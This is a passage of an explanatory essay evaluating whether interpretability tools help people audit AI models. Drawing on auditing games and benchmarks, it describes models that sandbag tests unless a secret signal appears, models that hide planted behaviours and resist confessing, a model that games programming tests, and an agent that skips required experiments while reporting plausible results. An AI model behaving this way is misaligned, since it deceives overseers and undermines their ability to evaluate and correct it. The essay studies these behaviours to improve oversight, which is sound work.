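Heat maps should have been more useful for a model that had learned to recognise backgrounds instead of dogs. In separate measurements on a model that distinguished birds from dogs, the maps did highlight the background. Participants gave the faulty model a median rating of 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, and a sound model 3 or 4. Most noted that the map hadn't highlighted the part of the picture they expected, but some still recommended the model.

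The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. It added a comparison group that saw only the predictions. The experimenters also warned some participants that the model might rely on misleading cues. The explanations were heat maps, lists of influential training pictures, or concept scores, which measure how much a model depends on concepts the user named in advance.

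| What people saw besides predictions | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The figures are median ratings. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, because no group clearly rejected the faulty model. The table is slightly more encouraging, because people with heat maps or concept scores rated the faulty model a point lower, while people with neither an explanation nor a warning rated it as highly as the sound one. A median of 3 won't stop a release, but it might lead someone to check the model again.

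The warning alone didn't help people spot the faulty model. People who got the warning without an explanation rated the faulty model 4 and the sound one 3. Only the group given both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Concept scores can reveal a hospital tag only if someone has included tags among the concepts.

The heat maps could also cause false alarms. The researchers put a tag on dog pictures and compared each model's maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The similarity scores, where 1 means identical, were 0.71 to 0.88 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for a model that ignored it. An overseer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have had little idea which model was faulty, however carefully they read the maps.

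More optimistically, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown cues, and it proposes a score for comparing any type of explanation on this task. A good score would show that an explanation contains useful information, but people might still overlook that information.

Heat maps are also limited because they can only highlight something that is already in the picture. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers that changed an image classifier's answer. For instance, a smiley-face sticker made it answer "bullfrog", and a fork sometimes made it answer "cicada". Even when they gave 16 heat-map methods pictures that already contained a trigger, most struggled to locate it better than a program that just marks edges.

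They then tested nine tools that create or search for images likely to produce a chosen wrong answer. For each tool, 100 people looked at its images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. No tool got people above 50% on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. People who saw the images from all nine tools did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. No tool reliably revealed triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as one that gave it the texture of elephant skin.

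The best tools clearly provided information, but participants had a much easier task than an overseer does. They knew a trigger existed, and they chose from a list that included the right answer. The survey couldn't measure false alarms, because every question involved a real trigger. Casper and colleagues point out that planted triggers tend to have unusually strong effects, so ordinary faults may be harder to find.

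### Teams that audited language models

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which teams of people investigated a language model with a hidden objective. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are meant to measure. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams found the objective.

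That result alone doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, since a team can also learn a lot by questioning a model or searching its training data. The game also included no sound models, so it didn't test whether teams would raise false alarms about them.

Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. One team prepared five models, including some sound ones. Two of the five did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret signal.

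A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models. In the first phase, it had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | After phase one | After phase two |
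|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Sound, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |

After phase one, the team was right about only one model, Oak, and that was partly luck. The team was more suspicious of Oak's results on a reasoning test, where Oak wasn't sandbagging, than of its results on the hacking challenges. It also wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", one of the two sandbagging models. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its estimates, but the team still flagged every model that wasn't sandbagging.

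The probes indicated deception in a sandbagging model on many tasks, and the team would have done somewhat better if it had relied on them. But the probes also gave false alarms, partly because of the double negatives, and the team found them hard to interpret and calibrate, so it had no good way to know that their evidence was useful.

Training worked better. One correct demonstration of the test was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbagging models, which is how the team caught Cedar. But training sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training for now to remove possible sandbagging, even if they can't tell which models need it.

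The game had one team of investigators and five models. Its designers chose the odd habits to cause false alarms, so the failure rate for ordinary models could be much lower.

### How much interpretability adds

*AuditBench* shows more clearly what each tool contributes. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open language model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and had learned not to admit it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool. The agent could always chat with the model, so the researchers could measure what each tool added to ordinary conversation.

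| What the agent could use besides chat | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many pieces of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many attempts to make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many supplied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A tool that alters internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used only the model's behaviour, which they tested with varied prompts written by a second AI model. Tools that read or changed internal activity helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. In those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models that had learned from example conversations, the average changed by less than one percentage point. With stronger training against confessing, it fell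 by three to four points.

In one case, an interpretability tool helped an agent discover a model's bias against AI regulation, but tools that used only the model's behaviour helped more. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts when it could only chat with the model. With a sparse autoencoder, whose active features included AI governance and regulation, it succeeded in 8 of 16. It succeeded in 15 of 16 with either of two behavioural tools.

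The benchmark hardly penalises false suspicions. Every model had a hidden behaviour, and the agent could submit ten guesses, only one of which had to be right. A tool that produces nine wrong ideas and one right one therefore gets full marks, although it could waste a lot of an overseer's time. The 13 models, of which only seven passed the check for a planted behaviour, also came from AuditBench, but they were built on a smaller model and are not the Llama versions used for these results.

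Tools that work on planted faults may not work on natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues note that the kinds of tools that didn't help with naturally occurring behaviour had done well in earlier audits. They think the tools did well there because narrow training leaves traces that are easy to recognise. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for concepts that are active in the network but appear nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural fault is often in the prompt itself, as when the names "max" and "min" misled Gemma, so no active concept looks out of place.

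Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones, because the people who plant them can deliberately disguise them. The team that prepared Cedar, for example, trained it to imitate a weaker model so that its mistakes would look genuine.

### When AI agents read the explanations

A large model has too many features and circuits for people to read, so developers are likely to give much of the reading to AI agents. But agents can miss evidence too. In AuditBench, they never used the text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The tool for encouraging honesty often produced false confessions from the models, which the agents then pursued instead of asking more productive questions.

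Agents also failed to draw the right conclusions from correct evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder's output included features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. The agents were running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use these tools well.

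Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 circuits from small networks. The researchers knew what each component did because the networks implemented short programs, such as one that calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x". The agents observed a component, suggested what it did, and then changed its activity to test the suggestion.

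The best agent assigned 79% of the 163 components the correct role out of five. Always choosing the most common role would have scored 44%. The agent that best described circuits' overall tasks was right 83% of the time, but the best descriptions of individual components averaged only 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In a smaller sample that people checked by hand, the stronger agents almost always proposed hypotheses that fit their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran 93% of its code successfully, but its experiments often didn't fully test its hypothesis.

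This is a problem for overseers because an untested explanation can look just as good as a tested one. On 31 of the circuits, Khan and colleagues also let Claude work without the required steps. Claude changed the network's activity in only 15 cases. In four others it never loaded the network, and inferred the answer from examples of inputs and outputs. Yet it described the task correctly as often as it did with the required steps, 76.7% of the time. Someone who read only the descriptions couldn't have told which were based on an experiment. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend letting people see the failed and incomplete experiments.

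Doing well on small artificial networks didn't guarantee success on a real one. When three agents explained ten components that Llama 3 uses to add three numbers, Claude was right about eight and partly right about two. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been best at describing tasks in the main test, was right about one and wrong about seven. It often mistook activity that only correlated with the right answer for a cause of it.

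The agents in this study started with a circuit that researchers had already found, and nobody asked them to look for a fault, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would audit a model. People could also do better than a given AI reader, as they did when Casper and colleagues gave the same trigger questions to CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

### Relying on the tools or using them for leads

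Developers already use interpretability on questions whose answers nobody can check. Karvonen and colleagues describe examples from Anthropic's system cards, its published reports on its models, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic used interpretability tools to investigate, for example, whether a model had recognised a test without mentioning it. Most of the findings come with caveats about how far to trust the tools. Karvonen and colleagues argue that researchers should test the tools on similar questions with known answers. Success would be a reason to trust the tools more, and failure would be a bad sign for their use on questions that nobody can check.

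Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will also require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret a system's output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. These duties start to apply on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for others. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to show by experiment that an explanation improves oversight. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since most of the law students who saw bail rules that didn't mention race or gender trusted the model despite an accurate warning.

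There is a reasonable case for relying on imperfect tools now. The investigators in the sandbagging game would have done better if they had trusted their probes more. An overseer who ignores a tool until it is fully reliable will ignore some correct alarms, and for some questions there may be no other evidence.

The more cautious approach is to use interpretability tools only to suggest hypotheses, and then to test these on the model's behaviour. A wrong suggestion then wastes time but doesn't lead directly to a wrong verdict. The tools also help where overseers most need it, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis was easier than thinking of the right one.

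Karvonen and colleagues doubt that current tools are much use even for this. They examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested why a model behaved oddly. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. But the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote those descriptions, which may have made guessing easier than the original search.

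*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) recommends having experts verify what AI systems produce instead of trying to earn users' trust with explanations after the fact. This is sensible for a medical diagnosis that later tests can confirm. It helps less with a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because its results would look good even if it behaved badly elsewhere.

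For now, the evidence favours using interpretability to look for possible faults wherever a behavioural test can then check them. Developers shouldn't stop ordinary testing just because the tool flags nothing. If no behavioural test is possible, they should at least report how often the tool detected planted faults and how often it flagged sound models. Those figures may be too optimistic for natural faults, but without them an overseer can't tell whether a model the tool doesn't flag is any more likely to be sound.
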